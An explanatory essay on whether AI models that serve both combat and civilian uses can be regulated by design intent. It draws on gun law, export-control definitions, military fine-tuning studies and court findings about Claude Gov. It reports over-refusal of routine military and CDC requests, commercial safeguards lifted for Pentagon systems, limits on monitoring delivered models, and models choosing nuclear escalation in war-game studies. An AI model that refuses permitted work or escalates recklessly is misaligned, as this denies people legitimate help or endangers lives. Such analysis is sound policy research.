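# Design intent as a basis for rules on AI models that serve both combat and civilian uses

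## What does it mean to regulate a thing by what it was designed for?

A design-intent rule covers a thing because of the use its maker developed it for, as shown by the thing's properties and the record of its development. Gun laws work partly this way, as do government export control lists, which cover parts specially designed for missiles but leave out most tractor parts. Such rules are easiest to apply when a thing has one main use. Large AI models often have none, and the same model can summarise a patient's notes and sort military sensor reports.

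### How a foundation model reaches its users

In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models introduced the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Lawyers and officials often use "general-purpose AI" to mean much the same thing.

Such a model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next, and they hold what the model has learned. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading system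 now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) describes the training exercise for language models as filling in missing words. The makers of a credit-scoring program start with a task, predicting whether a borrower will repay, and gather data about it. A language model's makers start instead with the fill-in exercise, and the model becomes able to translate, summarise or write code by learning to do it.

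Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller data set to change what a model does or how it behaves. For example, a hospital supplier might train a general model on a large collection of radiology images. Fine-tuning can take very little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples produced by stronger models. Wang and colleagues point out that someone can fine-tune a model without knowing how it was built, and that its builders need not know what it will later be tuned for.

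Most people use AI through a system, meaning one or more models with other software around them. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat window, web access and content filters. A chain of companies usually stands between the model and the person using it. Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26* describes an ordinary case. Anthropic, the developer, makes the model Claude, and Elation Health, the integrator, has built Claude into its patient-record software, used by more than 46,000 clinicians, to summarise charts. Sometimes another firm fine-tunes the model along the way. A developer can also publish the weights, making an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, and then there may be no contract with the user.

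### Five things a rule can depend on

People say "purpose" and mean quite different things by it. At least five are worth keeping apart.

Design intent is the use the maker developed a thing for. Evidence of it comes from the thing's features and from the maker's records, such as specifications, test results or the choice of training data.

The declared purpose is the use the maker announces. EU product law uses a version of this called "intended purpose", meaning the use a provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and documentation.

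The permitted purpose is what a contract allows the buyer to do. AI companies set it through usage policies, which state what customers may do with a model. A large customer, such as a government, may negotiate its own terms.

End use is what someone actually does with the thing. Many rules that cover end use also cover the end user, because a regulator can often learn who the buyer is more easily than what the buyer will do.

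Capability is what a thing can do, whoever owns it. A history of legal definitions of AI by Lenhart, Adams and colleagues for Aspen Digital includes a good example from a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly as one that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make chemical weapons. The definition did not consider what the developer intended.

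### A rifle, a truck and a tank of chlorine

A rifle is nearly always designed, advertised, sold and used for shooting, and it can shoot, so these five ways of classifying it agree. A rifle that has hung over a fireplace for forty years is still a firearm.

American gun law still covers weapons by capability as well as design intent. The Gun Control Act of 1968 applies to any weapon that "will or is designed to or may readily be converted to" fire a projectile by explosive force. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanderStok* (2025) shows why the broader wording matters. Companies had begun selling kits of parts for building working guns at home. Some sellers maintained that the kits were not firearms and sold them without background checks or serial numbers. Police forces submitted about 1,600 of the resulting untraceable guns for federal tracing in 2017, and more than 19,000 in 2021. One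 kit, sold as "Buy Build Shoot", took a first-time builder 21 minutes to assemble with common tools. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, reasoned that words like "weapon" usually name a thing by its intended function, even when the thing is unfinished, and that this kit's function was obvious. The Court held only that the Act covers some kits. Gorsuch conceded that others might be too incomplete to count, and compared the difficulty of drawing the line to deciding when a heap of sand stops being a heap as grains are removed.

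Congress also included starter guns in the same Act by name, although they are designed to fire only blanks. The maker blocks the barrel, but a person with no special knowledge can convert the gun to live fire in under an hour. A tool that drives nails with an explosive charge can expel a projectile, but the Act does not cover it because it is not an instrument of combat.

Design intent is harder to apply to a truck. Its maker designed it to carry loads along roads, so an army uses it as designed whether it carries flour or artillery shells. If the maker adds armour or a gun mount, the design indicates a military purpose, and export officials look for such features when they decide whether an item is "specially designed" for a military function. For the plain truck, they have to look at the buyer. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes catch-all controls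 that can require a licence for unlisted items if they are going into nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to a military end use in a country under a UN arms embargo. If a grocer and an embargoed army ordered the same truck, only the army's order would need a licence.

Chlorine makes water safe to drink, but breathing in a large amount fills the lungs with fluid. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not ban it. The OPCW, which enforces the treaty, explains in *What is a Chemical Weapon?* that a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless someone makes, stores or uses it for a purpose the treaty allows, in a type and quantity that suit that purpose. The purpose that matters is the holder's, so a drum of chlorine can become a weapon when it changes hands, even if the chemical itself stays the same.

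Chlorine sold for civilian use may have been turned into a weapon in Sudan. Kimball (2026), in *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon*, summarises an investigation by the broadcaster France 24, which found strong evidence that the Sudanese army dropped barrels of chlorine near an oil refinery in September 2024. The Indian exporter, Chemtrade, said the importer had assured it that the chlorine was "only to treat potable water". This was plausible because an estimated 17 million people in Sudan lack safe drinking water. C4ADS, a nonprofit that worked through the trade records with France 24, linked the shipments to a cylinder number visible in images of the containers, and traced the likely diversion to an importer whose majority owner is a sanctioned, army-affiliated group. It thinks Chemtrade did not know. Sudan's government denies using chemical weapons, and the diversion is an inference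 from records. If the inference is right, the maker's intent and the stated purpose were both peaceful until the chlorine reached port, but neither prevented its use as a weapon.

### Why lawmakers like intent rules

Lawmakers keep writing these rules anyway, and they have practical reasons.

One reason to regulate a thing by what it was designed for is to protect trade. Chlorine and trucks can both kill people, so a rule based on capability alone would require licences for both. A rule based on design intent lets regulators leave nearly all ordinary goods alone. Brockmann likewise argues that export controls cannot cover every transfer of widely applicable AI models and training data without seriously disrupting commerce and AI development.

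Intent rules also put the duty on the party that knows the product. Wang and colleagues write that this works well for AI built for a single job, where developer and customer often create the system together and both can foresee how it might do harm. Foreseeability matters a great deal in liability law, and is part of why telephone makers are not liable for crimes that people plan by phone.

A rule based on design intent can apply before anyone uses the product. A gun dealer runs the background check before completing a sale, and an exporter applies for the licence before shipping. A regulator who considers only end use has to wait for that use or guess what it will be.

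These advantages depend on a maker who had a particular use in mind. Wang and colleagues argue that general-purpose models have no common purpose across their applications, and that developers will find many eventual uses hard or impossible to foresee. They still hold developers responsible, since a few firms control the models that everyone else builds on. Hickey (2024) warns in *The GPT Dilemma*, a paper written at OpenAI, that broad capability makes a civilian model easy to adapt to military work and makes the two kinds of use harder to tell apart.

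### One model, three sales

An invented example makes the difficulty easier to handle, and it will serve from here on. Call the model M. A company trains M on a broad mix of text and code with no particular customer in mind, and its manual describes M as a tool for "analysing and writing text". The company then makes three sales:

- A hospital buys M to summarise patients' notes.
- An army buys M to plan supply convoys.
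- The same army buys M to rank possible targets from sensor reports, for an officer who decides what to strike.

The weights are identical in each sale. M, the company and its customers are fictional, but each sale has a real counterpart. Elation's chart summaries resemble the hospital's use. For convoys, the U.S. Army's *AI-Driven Sustainment in Contested Logistics* describes AI tools that combine threat intelligence, terrain data and weather forecasts to route deliveries away from ambushes.

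The nearest real counterpart to M in targeting is Claude, which was used in the American strikes on Iran that began in February 2026, though reports differ somewhat on what it did. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the US military used Claude for target identification, among other things. The Decoder relays a Washington Post account that Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting system with Claude inside it, suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), Claude does not directly recommend targets, but helps Maven's other modules work together and gives operators a simpler way to use them. The article adds that much of Maven is older than any language model. Both versions could be true, since Maven could rank targets while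 Claude has a smaller role within it. M's case is simpler because M does the ranking itself.

The five things a rule can depend on look like this for M:

| | Hospital notes | Supply convoys | Target ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design intent | General work with text | General work with text | General work with text |
| Declared purpose | "Analysing and writing text" | "Analysing and writing text" | "Analysing and writing text" |
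| Permitted purpose | Summarising notes | Planning logistics | Ranking possible targets |
| End use | A doctor reads a summary | An officer picks a route | An officer picks a target |
| Capability | All three tasks | All three tasks | All three tasks |

Only the contract and the end use differ between columns. M is much closer to the truck than to the rifle, because ranking targets from written reports is text analysis, just as hauling shells is carrying a load. The convoy sale is also awkward, because the customer is military but the work is close to what any haulage firm does.

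### What counts as coherent

Coherence here means passing three tests.

The rule has to give one answer for each case, meaning one product going to one buyer for one use, so it may treat M's three sales differently and still pass. It fails if two careful officials with the same facts could reasonably reach opposite answers about the same sale. Every rule has some unclear cases, as Gorsuch's heap of sand suggests, but the problem is serious when ordinary cases are unclear.

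Nobody can inspect an intention directly, so a workable rule needs something to measure in its place that somebody other than the maker can check. Under the OPCW's principle about type and quantity, an inspector can compare a stock of chlorine with what a waterworks needs. The US firearms agency looks at the time, tools and expertise it takes to finish a kit. For AI, SIPRI suggests looking at training data, because how it is selected and labelled tends to reflect the goals of whoever did the work. That helps with a data set an arms maker commissioned for itself, but much less with a model like M.

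Finally, relabelling a product must not change whether a rule covers it. A rule fails this test if a seller can escape it by printing "not a firearm" on the box, or an importer by writing "water treatment" on the form. A rule can pass this test and still do a poor job if producers avoid it by changing how they make the product. Wang and colleagues recall that EU law on genetically modified crops covered those made with recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may carry comparable or greater risks.

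A coherent rule can still be a bad rule. A limit on the computing power used to train a model would pass all three tests fairly easily, but Wang and colleagues object that such limits can miss a misinformation bot trained with little computing power and restrict a harmless climate model.

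## Does training give a model a purpose?

M's design intent was the same in all three sales because its maker had no customer in mind. Real developers do more to a model after pre-training. They fine-tune it, train it to refuse some requests, run monitoring software around it and help customers connect it to other programs. Any of these steps could give the model a military or medical purpose, and some do. But the steps that tie a model most closely to combat tend to come late, and often someone other than the developer carries them out without changing the model itself.

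### How a civilian model becomes a military one

*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of the early steps. The researchers, from Korean universities and the South Korean defence company Hanwha Systems, set out to build a language model for defence. They started with Qwen3-8B-Base, a general, already pre-trained open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further.

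They first continued the pre-training on about 107 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of public American military manuals and government documents, mixed with 10 million tokens of ordinary web text. They then fine-tuned the model on questions with worked answers. Of these, 255,000 were about defence, drawn from the manuals and ten years of military news, and 939,000 were about other subjects. In a second round, they kept the defence questions and cut the general ones to 100,000. Last, they trained the model to prefer better answers over worse ones, using 19,000 defence pairs and 273,000 general pairs.

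Even in a model that a defence company helped build for defence, general examples outnumber defence ones by nearly four to one in the first round of fine-tuning and by fourteen to one at the end. The general examples keep the model able to follow instructions, which staff officers and nurses both need. The military examples mostly cover vocabulary, doctrine and recent events. None of the eight question types involves picking a target, and typical questions ask what a unit's role is or why a navy held an exercise.

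SIPRI's advice to look at training data works well on a model like this, because the researchers deliberately chose military documents and recorded how they did so. The same advice helps an inspector very little with pre-training, because text that teaches a model grammar, geography and arithmetic supports every later use, including military work. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a handbook and a mission report, and it did well without military fine-tuning.

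A military label does not imply that a model is used for combat. The Pentagon describes ChatGPT Mil, its own version of ChatGPT, as "tailored to warfighter needs", but Fortune (2026) reports that the vast majority of military work is unclassified, much of it routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting.

### The case for separate military models

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, were early to argue that pre-training is less neutral than this suggests. Commercial models learn from text about real people, some of it scraped from the web and some bought from data brokers. Companies gathered such data to target advertising or tune search results, but the same details help an army or a spy agency find and follow individuals. The researchers argue that a model can therefore become useful for surveillance and targeting without anyone designing it for that.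 Attackers can also recover training data by querying a finished model, so a model trained on Americans' data might help America's enemies. As a warning, the researchers cite Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy, Israeli systems that relied on personal data and, they write, contributed to heavy civilian deaths in Gaza.

The last step of this argument is the weakest. Khlaaf and her co-authors acknowledge that the Israeli systems are not foundation models. The closest case they cite involves smart glasses, where someone used a language model to work out a stranger's name and job from face-search results. The personal details came from those results, not from anything the model had memorised.

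Khlaaf and colleagues are also concerned about traceability. Builders of military and safety-critical equipment have to document where every component came from, and nobody can do that for billions of web pages and the many people who label data and grade answers. Somebody could plant malicious text on the web and wait for a developer to collect it. They conclude that military AI may need to be kept separate from commercial models, and they ask governments to assess whether military-only models are feasible without commercial sources. They concede that such models would still make mistakes and leak training data to a determined attacker.

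Training separate models for the military would make an intent rule more workable, since a model that a defence ministry trained for itself would have an obvious design intent. The cost is a serious drawback, though a superpower could afford the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to build a leading system. Getting enough data is harder. Park and colleagues collected more than 8,000 public US defence documents, a tiny fraction of the text used in pre-training. A military that wanted a fluent general model would probably have to train it on the same web pages as everyone else, including the personal details in them, so the expense would not remove that problem.

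Fine-tuning a civilian model is far cheaper. EdgeRunner AI, an American vendor, trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents and websites. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis et al., 2025) compares the result with GPT-5, then one of the strongest models, on four military question sets at three settings each. The small model won three of the twelve comparisons, lost two and tied seven, and it kept almost all of its general ability.

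There is some reason to doubt those ties. The cyber operations test had only 142 questions, too few to separate the two models, so it counted as a tie even though the military model's error at the medium setting was 39% higher than GPT-5's. The vendor also wrote the tests and keeps them private. Still, the result suggests that a specialised model small enough to run on a laptop can get close to a much larger one on textbook military knowledge. It does not solve the problem Khlaaf and her co-authors raised, because a fine-tuned model inherits the training data of the civilian model it was built from.

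A separate model can also fall behind. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September 2026 that relying on a single model had been a mistake, because the leader in AI changes every month and the military could be left with a weaker model. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department now uses several commercial models instead. According to an article from George Washington University, the department's AI office will focus on getting tailored models quickly from the major AI companies.

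Separation also has drawbacks outside the model. An official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, which they said was because the government systems had no agents and no access to their inbox.

The Decoder reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon had discussed a middle course, in which AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified data, such as surveillance reports, inside accredited data centres. The weights of these versions would differ from the civilian ones for a military reason, but the evidence would be classified, so only people with clearance could check it.

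### Three layers on Claude, and what the government version changes

Anthropic already sells a separate line for government, Claude Gov, which the Pentagon has used since March 2025. The company's lawsuit against the Pentagon put many details about Claude Gov on the public record. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on August 27, describes three layers of protection on the commercial model. Nearly all of the facts below were undisputed. Anthropic supplied the descriptions of what Claude Gov handles better.

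| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | "Alignment" training, which aims to make the model follow human values and intentions | Refuses less with classified material; better at defence documents and at languages that matter for national security |
| Monitoring software | Detects harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene | Records a risk score for prompts but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
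| Usage policy | Standard terms | Fewer restrictions, with foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations allowed; mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare banned |

The usage policy in the right-hand column is only a promise. Once Anthropic has supplied the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, the company cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The weights stay fixed after delivery, so changing the model's behaviour would mean training a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before anyone used it. The court therefore called the policy's limit "purely contractual".

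Training can't easily enforce the two bans instead. A trained refusal stays in the weights when they are copied, but the bans depend on facts that may never appear in a prompt. Suppose the army's software prompts M to rank forty possible targets. The prompt looks the same whether an officer will study the list or a drone will act on it. A request to summarise one person's phone records also looks the same whether the analyst has one suspect or is working through a million people.

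Refusal training can also wrongly block civilian work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Presumably the model, which was tuned for the general public, treated routine questions from disease specialists as dangerous. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency, and the court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the company's solution.

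The CDC is a civilian agency, yet it had trouble because it lacked a model tailored to government. Its case shows that refusals depend on the subject of a request and have little to do with the labels "military" and "civilian." The market for Claude Gov also crosses those labels. Anthropic describes the models as built exclusively for national security customers, but in August 2025 it announced an agreement to supply them to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts.

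### What models refuse

How ordinary models respond to military questions depends heavily on how somebody asks. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) had US Army veterans write 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask and that a model might consider unsafe. They then tested 31 public models and three military ones. Among the public models, DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, answered the most questions (66.7%) and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano answered the fewest (1.5%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 46.6%, refused 33.5%, returned nothing for 12.8% and mostly dodged the rest. The team, again from EdgeRunner, sells military models and chose questions likely to trigger refusals, so these rates are a poor guide to typical use.

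Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *ARMOR 2025*. Their 519 multiple-choice questions cover the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and they removed violent wording by hand. The 21 models they tested averaged between 81% and 95% correct, and none refused more than about 2% of the questions. GPT-5 Mini scored 94.3% on these questions but refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions.

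This suggests that refusal training leads models to refuse certain kinds of request, and that military subject matter alone doesn't trigger a refusal. But a few of the refusals in *ARMOR 2025* seem to have been triggered by words such as "engage", which is ordinary military language for attacking a target.

EdgeRunner 20B is a more surprising case. After fine-tuning on 1.6 million military records, it still refused 96.7% of the veterans' questions, compared with 97.0% for its civilian parent, gpt-oss-20b. The fine-tuning added military knowledge but barely changed how often the model refused. An inspector who looked only at the fine-tuning data would have called it a model for soldiers, but a soldier who tried to use it might have disagreed because of the refusals.

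A definition of a model's purpose can also include its refusal rate. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document, released in a freedom-of-information case, that defined "OpenAI Mission Models" as models "designed for national security use cases" with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed that language in a draft and the company rejected it. The Pentagon's lawyer confirmed the document as final but later withdrew the confirmation. A spokesman said that no active OpenAI contract contains the phrase about refusal rates.

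The dispute over that document is unresolved, but some AI companies have loosened their safeguards for military customers. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that by February 2026 ChatGPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok were running on the Pentagon's unclassified systems, and that their makers had lifted the ordinary safeguards for that purpose.

### Connecting the model to sensors and tools

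M's use becomes specific to combat at integration, when someone connects the model to outside data and tools. To rank targets, M needs a feed of sensor reports, a map, instructions about what counts as a target and a screen where the officer sees the list. A hospital builds something similar from patient records and a screen for the doctor. The engineering is of the same kind in both places, but the data, instructions and consequences differ, and M's maker supplies neither the data nor the instructions.

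Maven, the targeting system that used Claude during the strikes on Iran, is a test of whether purpose belongs to a model or to the system that uses it. In September 2026, Michael told Vincent and other reporters that all of the Maven work had moved to other companies' models months earlier. He said that users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Michael was on the other side of the dispute with Anthropic, so he may not be an impartial judge of the replacements. But Maven was still a targeting system after the Pentagon replaced its language model, which suggests that its purpose did not come from the model.

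### How general models behave in war games

A model can also bring habits to military work that nobody trained it to have. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes one of the best-known early experiments on this, in which Rivera and colleagues in 2024 had five commercial models play eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Games opened in peace, with an invasion or with a cyber-attack, and the models chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a war. Every model escalated, sometimes suddenly and sometimes as far as nuclear weapons, and none became calmer during a game. In another 2024 study, Lamparth and colleagues found that models in a simulated US–China crisis were more aggressive than national security experts and that the framing of the scenario easily swayed them.

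Newer models reason better but are not obviously less prone to escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

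GPT-5.2 also behaved quite differently in games with and without a deadline. It went nuclear in 17% of the games without one and in every game with one. The sample is only 21 games, and Payne cautions that the games with deadlines differed in other ways too.

A much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, came in August 2026 from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked eight models to recommend one option from a fixed list. They gave each model every prompt five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, from another Chinese developer. Nearly all of these recommended threats.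 Nuclear use made up less than 2% of every model's recommendations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

That is hard to reconcile with Claude's 86% in Payne's games. The versions differ slightly, but the set-up probably matters more. Payne's models played leaders in an ongoing conflict with an opponent who retaliated, while Jensen's played advisers who answered one question. A single figure for how warlike Claude is would be misleading, whether it was high or low.

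The inconsistency may be the worst finding for anyone who wants advice from such a model. All five runs of the same prompt agreed in only 43% of the crisis cases, and in 24% a model recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. The models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. *Managing Escalation* describes an older study in which models were instead most aggressive in the American role, though that study covered foreign policy more broadly. Hardly any model refused to take part. GLM, the model with the most missing answers, refused five times in more than 47,000 attempts.

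Probably no developer set out to produce these patterns. A regulator who asked what the models were for and read the whole design record would have learned nothing about the patterns.

### Designed for a use, or fit for it

A model can be bad at the job it was designed for, or good at one its maker never considered. EdgeRunner 20B was designed for soldiers but refused most of their hardest questions. GPT-5, a general model, did about as well as EdgeRunner 20B on a set of military exams. Design intent is the reason somebody made a model, and the evidence for it lies in the past. Fitness is how well the model performs a stated task, and somebody has to test it again for each new task and version.

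Anthropic's usage policy combines purpose and readiness, ruling out "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". When chief executive Dario Amodei explained the company's two bans to the Pentagon, he relied mainly on readiness for the ban on lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's position was that Claude was not yet reliable enough for that use, given how grave a mistake could be. Better results could in principle overturn that objection. For the ban on surveillance, Amodei also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law never anticipated, an objection that better test results would not resolve.

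To test whether a model is fit for a task, Khlaaf and colleagues favour the approach of defence and safety engineers, who judge a system against a claim narrow enough to prove false. "M is good at ranking targets" is too vague, but an army could test a claim like "given a hundred sites, five of them hospitals, M puts a hospital in its top ten less than once in a thousand lists" before it bought the model. The test also has to be repeated. Johansson and Riihonen noticed that Copilot answered differently when they repeated a conversation on another day, and they saw this inconsistency as a major concern for any military application.

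Jensen and colleagues warn that a model deployed with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the bare model in their experiment and needs its own evaluation. Some of this testing already happens. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before operational use, with prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with earlier baselines and with human responses. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these evaluations.

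Under this arrangement, the people who know the use do the testing, which is sensible, but outsiders can check little of it. EdgeRunner offers audits of its private exams only to US service members and civil servants. The published studies test models on written questions and invented crises. None measures how well a model ranks real targets from real sensor reports, which is the task in M's third sale.

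## How does export-control law decide whether something was designed for military use?

Export licensing officials have to judge a product's military character before it ships, usually from paperwork. They use two kinds of rules. Control lists describe goods, software and technology that need a licence because of what they are. Catch-all controls apply because of the buyer or the planned use, for example when an embargoed army wants to buy an ordinary truck.

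Regulators can relax list controls without relaxing controls on military buyers, as the US did in August 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports, raised the flight time at which certain small drones face national security controls from 30 minutes to three hours, but kept its controls on military buyers of those drones. An exporter can now more easily send a drone with a two-hour flight time to a foreign surveyor, but still needs a licence to sell one to the Chinese army.

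### Who writes the lists

Most Western control lists descend from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of 42 states formed in 1996 to replace COCOM, the West's Cold War export-control body. The group agrees on a munitions list and a dual-use list, which each member writes into its own law and enforces through its own licences. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI explains that AI fits into these lists as software and technology, which have their own munitions entries, ML21 and ML22, and companion categories for each controlled dual-use item. Software needs a licence if a list describes it by technical parameters, or if it was "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a controlled item. Members differ in how strictly they apply that phrase, so a program can need a licence in one country but not in another.

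The European Union's Regulation 2021/821 defines dual-use items as those that can serve both civil and military purposes. M fits that definition, but its export would need a licence only if it were on the regulation's list or fell under a catch-all, such as the one for embargoed countries. Another catch-all covers unlisted technology that could serve repression, but only if it was specially designed for covert surveillance. M would probably fall outside that control even if a secret police force used it to search phone records.

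None of these lists has an obvious place for a general-purpose model. CFG's *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 brief from a Brussels think tank, found that no widely accepted multilateral framework explicitly classified advanced AI models as dual-use. Brockmann wrote in 2026 that the way the standards apply to AI is still open to interpretation.

The United States has two export-control regimes. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the weapons, software and know-how on the US Munitions List, and tries to keep that list to articles and services that give "a critical military or intelligence advantage". BIS runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items and a "600 series" of military items that the Munitions List leaves out. An exporter checks the Munitions List first. BIS warns in its guidance that the exporter may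 have to apply the term "specially designed" three times, once under ITAR and twice under the EAR. A product that falls under the EAR but matches no entry is classified as "EAR99" and can usually be shipped without a licence unless the buyer or destination is restricted.

Many entries in eCFR's *The United States Munitions List*, the government's online text, do not depend on intent. The list begins with firearms that use caseless ammunition and fully automatic firearms up to .50 calibre. Such a gun would be on the list even if its maker had built it for a museum. Intent matters where an entry covers things "specially designed" for some purpose.

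### What "specially designed" catches

People argued for decades about what "specially designed" means in export-control law. American delegates told COCOM in 1975 that it meant equipment used solely for a particular purpose, but a US court later rejected that reading. Under the delegates' definition, an AI model with both combat and civilian uses would never count as specially designed for military use.

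Both US regimes now define "specially designed" in two steps. A broad test catches items, and then a set of exceptions, which export lawyers call releases, excludes some of them. The ITAR definition, eCFR's *Specially designed*, catches a product in either of two ways.

A product counts as specially designed if, "as a result of development", it has properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the performance or function that the control list describes. The example in the ITAR text is an underwater vehicle built to dock with a submarine and carry divers. BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, the EAR text, has a more useful example, a garage door opener. Like a remote detonator, the opener sends a coded signal that makes another machine act. But it is not specially designed for setting off explosives, because it has a short range and its encoding is simpler than a detonator usually needs. A device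 with long range, advanced encoding and signals specific to blasting caps would count.

Software also counts if it is "for use in or with" a listed article. This test is much wider because it covers almost any software made for a weapon to run on.

M is only partly like the garage door opener. M's maker did not develop it to find targets, and whatever lets it rank them also lets it sort a hospital's referrals by urgency. But BIS excuses the opener largely because it would make a poor detonator, and M might be quite good at ranking targets. An official who followed the example closely would have to test how well M ranks targets, and could end up deciding the case on capability.

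The wider test is the bigger worry for M's maker. If the army in the third sale runs M on a targeting system on the Munitions List, M becomes software for use with a listed article, and its maker needs one of the releases.

### How software gets out again

The ITAR definition has five releases, and software caught by the first step escapes if any one of them applies:

- The State Department has already ruled that the product belongs under the EAR.
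- The product is a screw, washer, spring or similar small part.
- It has the same function, performance, form and fit as something already in production for use with unlisted goods.
- Its maker developed it knowing that people would use it with both listed and unlisted goods.
- Its maker developed it as a general-purpose product, with no knowledge of use with a particular product, such as the F/A-18 fighter, or a type of product, such as aircraft.

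The EAR has much the same set, plus a release for things developed for goods that face only the lightest controls or none.

The general-purpose release closely fits M, which the company trained with no customer in mind. Its weak point is the word "knowledge", which under both regimes includes awareness of a high probability. Under ITAR, an official can infer that awareness from a person's wilful avoidance of facts. A large AI developer in 2026 almost certainly knows that armies will use its models, but the knowledge has to concern a particular product or type of product, and a vague expectation of military customers probably isn't specific enough. If the developer did foresee M being used in a targeting system, it can turn to the release for mixed use, because it also foresaw use in hospitals.

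An item is not controlled if its maker foresaw no particular use or foresaw both military and civilian uses, but it remains controlled if the maker foresaw only use in weapons. This narrow idea of design intent heavily favours general models.

To use either of these two releases, the maker has to prove its case from "documents contemporaneous with its development, in their totality", such as concept designs, marketing plans, patent declarations and contracts. A maker with no such documents cannot use either release, whatever it intended.

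Officials can't inspect an intention, but they can read documents. These have to date from the development work, so a label that the seller adds after the export office calls won't help. The documents are less reliable when their author knows the rule. A company that hopes to sell to armies could write a marketing plan about hospitals in the first month of training. Reading the documents as a whole gives some protection, since contracts and budgets are harder to fake than plans. But the regulation's examples come from an age of hardware and omit the records that would reveal most about a model, such as its data sets, fine-tuning runs and test results.

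A rival could train a model identical to M and keep no records. If the army runs both models on its listed targeting system, M is released from control but the rival's model may not be, even though no test could tell them apart. The rival's best chance is the release for products that match something already in production. If it sells the same weights to hospitals, it can argue that the army's copy matches the hospital product.

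Whether that argument works depends on how an official describes what the model does. For software, BIS defines "form" as the design, logic flow and algorithms, which are the same in both copies. It defines "function" as the action the software performs. The hospital's copy and the army's copy have the same function if both are described as analysing text, but not if the army's copy is described as ranking targets. The definition doesn't settle which description is right, so two careful officials could disagree about an ordinary sale. The rule would then fail the first test of coherence, which is that it gives one answer for each case.

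### "Required" technology and training data

M's weights may not be software. The EAR defines software as one or more programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions, while weights are a long list of numbers. The EAR's other category, technology, means information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, and its examples include models, formulae and tables. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a 2026 essay on Harvard Law Review's blog, says the weights are probably technology. Brockmann thinks AI models can fall into either category.

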